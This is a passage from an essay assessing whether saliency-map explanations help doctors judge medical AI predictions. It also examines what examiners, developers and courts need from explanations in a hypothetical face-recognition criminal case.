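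By my calculation from the ratings for each scan, the heatmaps averaged 6.2 when the AI was right and 5.3 when it was wrong. The AI made only three errors, which is far too few to show whether that difference is real. The two lowest-rated heatmaps, at 3.1 and 3.9, were for correct predictions.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* uses the same ratings to argue that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept advice. Heatmaps received an average rating of 6.45 in the 649 decisions where the doctor's final answer agreed with the AI's, and 3.82 in the 95 where it did not. The difference remained after adjusting for how difficult each scan was.

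This is weaker evidence than it looks. Doctors changed only 13 of 759 answers after seeing a heatmap, so nearly all of those who disagreed with the AI had already done so before they saw it. A doctor who has decided that a tumour is low-grade will probably rate a map poorly if it is meant to support the opposite answer. Much of the difference may therefore exist because doctors who already agreed with the AI found its maps more plausible, rather than because the maps persuaded them.

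The doctors' comments suggest why the maps did not help more. One doctor was puzzled that a map highlighted a possible area of dead tissue but not a larger one nearby. Others wanted to know what the highlighted features were and why they indicated a particular grade. A heatmap shows only a location, which is little help to a doctor who has already found the tumour.

### Do convincing explanations accompany correct answers?

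The automatic tests of 16 methods on brain-tumour and knee-lesion models avoid the problem of having only three errors. Researchers scored each map by how much of it fell on the area people had marked. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports that they found no statistical difference in plausibility between maps for right and wrong predictions.

The detailed results are slightly more favourable. On the brain scans, six of the 16 methods produced reliably more plausible maps when the model was right. But the scores for right and wrong predictions overlapped heavily, and part of the difference came from maps of high-grade tumours scoring higher overall. On the knee scans, no method showed a difference. A doctor using these maps could not have accepted 90% of the model's right predictions while accepting only 40% of its wrong ones.

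*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports better results from experiments that included radiologists. Some radiologists saw only the AI's answers, while others also saw heatmaps. This design has an advantage over the study of neurosurgeons, who had already answered twice before they saw a heatmap and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. However, the radiologists with heatmaps averaged 15.4 years' experience, compared with 11.9 for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it may have contributed to their better performance.

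Overlap scores also predict unreliably what people will think of an explanation. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied systems that answer questions and point to the sentences behind each answer. The systems' overlap with sentences chosen by annotators correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations. The paper also found that such scores become less informative the more developers use them, because systems get better at raising the score without becoming more useful.

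Overlap scores may be more useful for explanation maps of medical images. On brain scans, a score based on marked tumours correlated at 0.59 with doctors' average ratings of the maps. But even a perfectly correlated score would only predict which maps doctors like, and the neurosurgeons' results show that a reasonably well-liked map doesn't necessarily improve their decisions.

### A face match in a criminal case

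Suppose police search a database with a frame from a shop camera, and a face matcher returns a man's custody photograph. A forensic examiner compares the two pictures, and the case goes to court. In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics and Facial Forensic Algorithms*, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) adapt a set of principles to face recognition. NIST later published these principles for AI in general. An explanation must be both accurate and understandable to its audience, and the examiner, the matcher's developer and the court have different questions.

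The examiner needs help with one pair of faces. According to *Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability*, trained examiners compare faces feature by feature. A map could direct them to a region they had neglected, but they would also want to know whether the matcher responded to the shape of the ear lobe or to a shadow, and a patch of colour over the ear doesn't show that.

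The examiner should also record a judgment before seeing the map. An examiner who looks at the ears because the map highlighted them, and then reports that the ears are similar, has not independently supported the match. Making the map available on request afterwards would suit many people. Two-thirds of the neurosurgeons wanted an explanation for fewer than 30% of the scans, and they were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI.

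The developer needs thousands of maps rather than one, especially maps from false matches. If many of them highlight the same corner of the frame, the matcher may have learned something about the camera. The developer can then cover that corner, test new cameras and retrain the matcher if necessary. Maps that look odd to people are the most useful here, so choosing a method for its plausible maps could hide the faults the developer is looking for.

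The court needs to know how strongly a match supports the claim that the pictures show the same man. Suppose that, on clear photographs, the matcher reports a match for 95% of pairs showing the same person and 0.1% of pairs showing different people. A match is then 950 times more likely if the pictures show the same person than if they show different people. On dim frames from shop cameras, the rates might be 80% and 2%, which would make a match only 40 times more likely. The court needs the ratio for dim frames in this case, which no saliency map contains.

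A convincing map strengthens the evidence only if such maps are more common for true matches than for false ones. If 90% of true matches and 90% of false matches come with a map centred on the eyes, the map adds no evidence. Similarly, one of the neurosurgeons would accept a medical AI system that gave no explanation if it had performed very well on a thousand patients.

How the police found the man also matters. If they searched a million photographs of other people, and the matcher wrongly reports a match for 2% of such photographs, it would return about 20,000 false matches. An explanation method could produce a map for each one, and a faithful map of a lookalike would highlight features that do look alike. The man's lawyer would do better to ask how often the matcher confuses different people in frames of this quality than why it highlighted his eyes.
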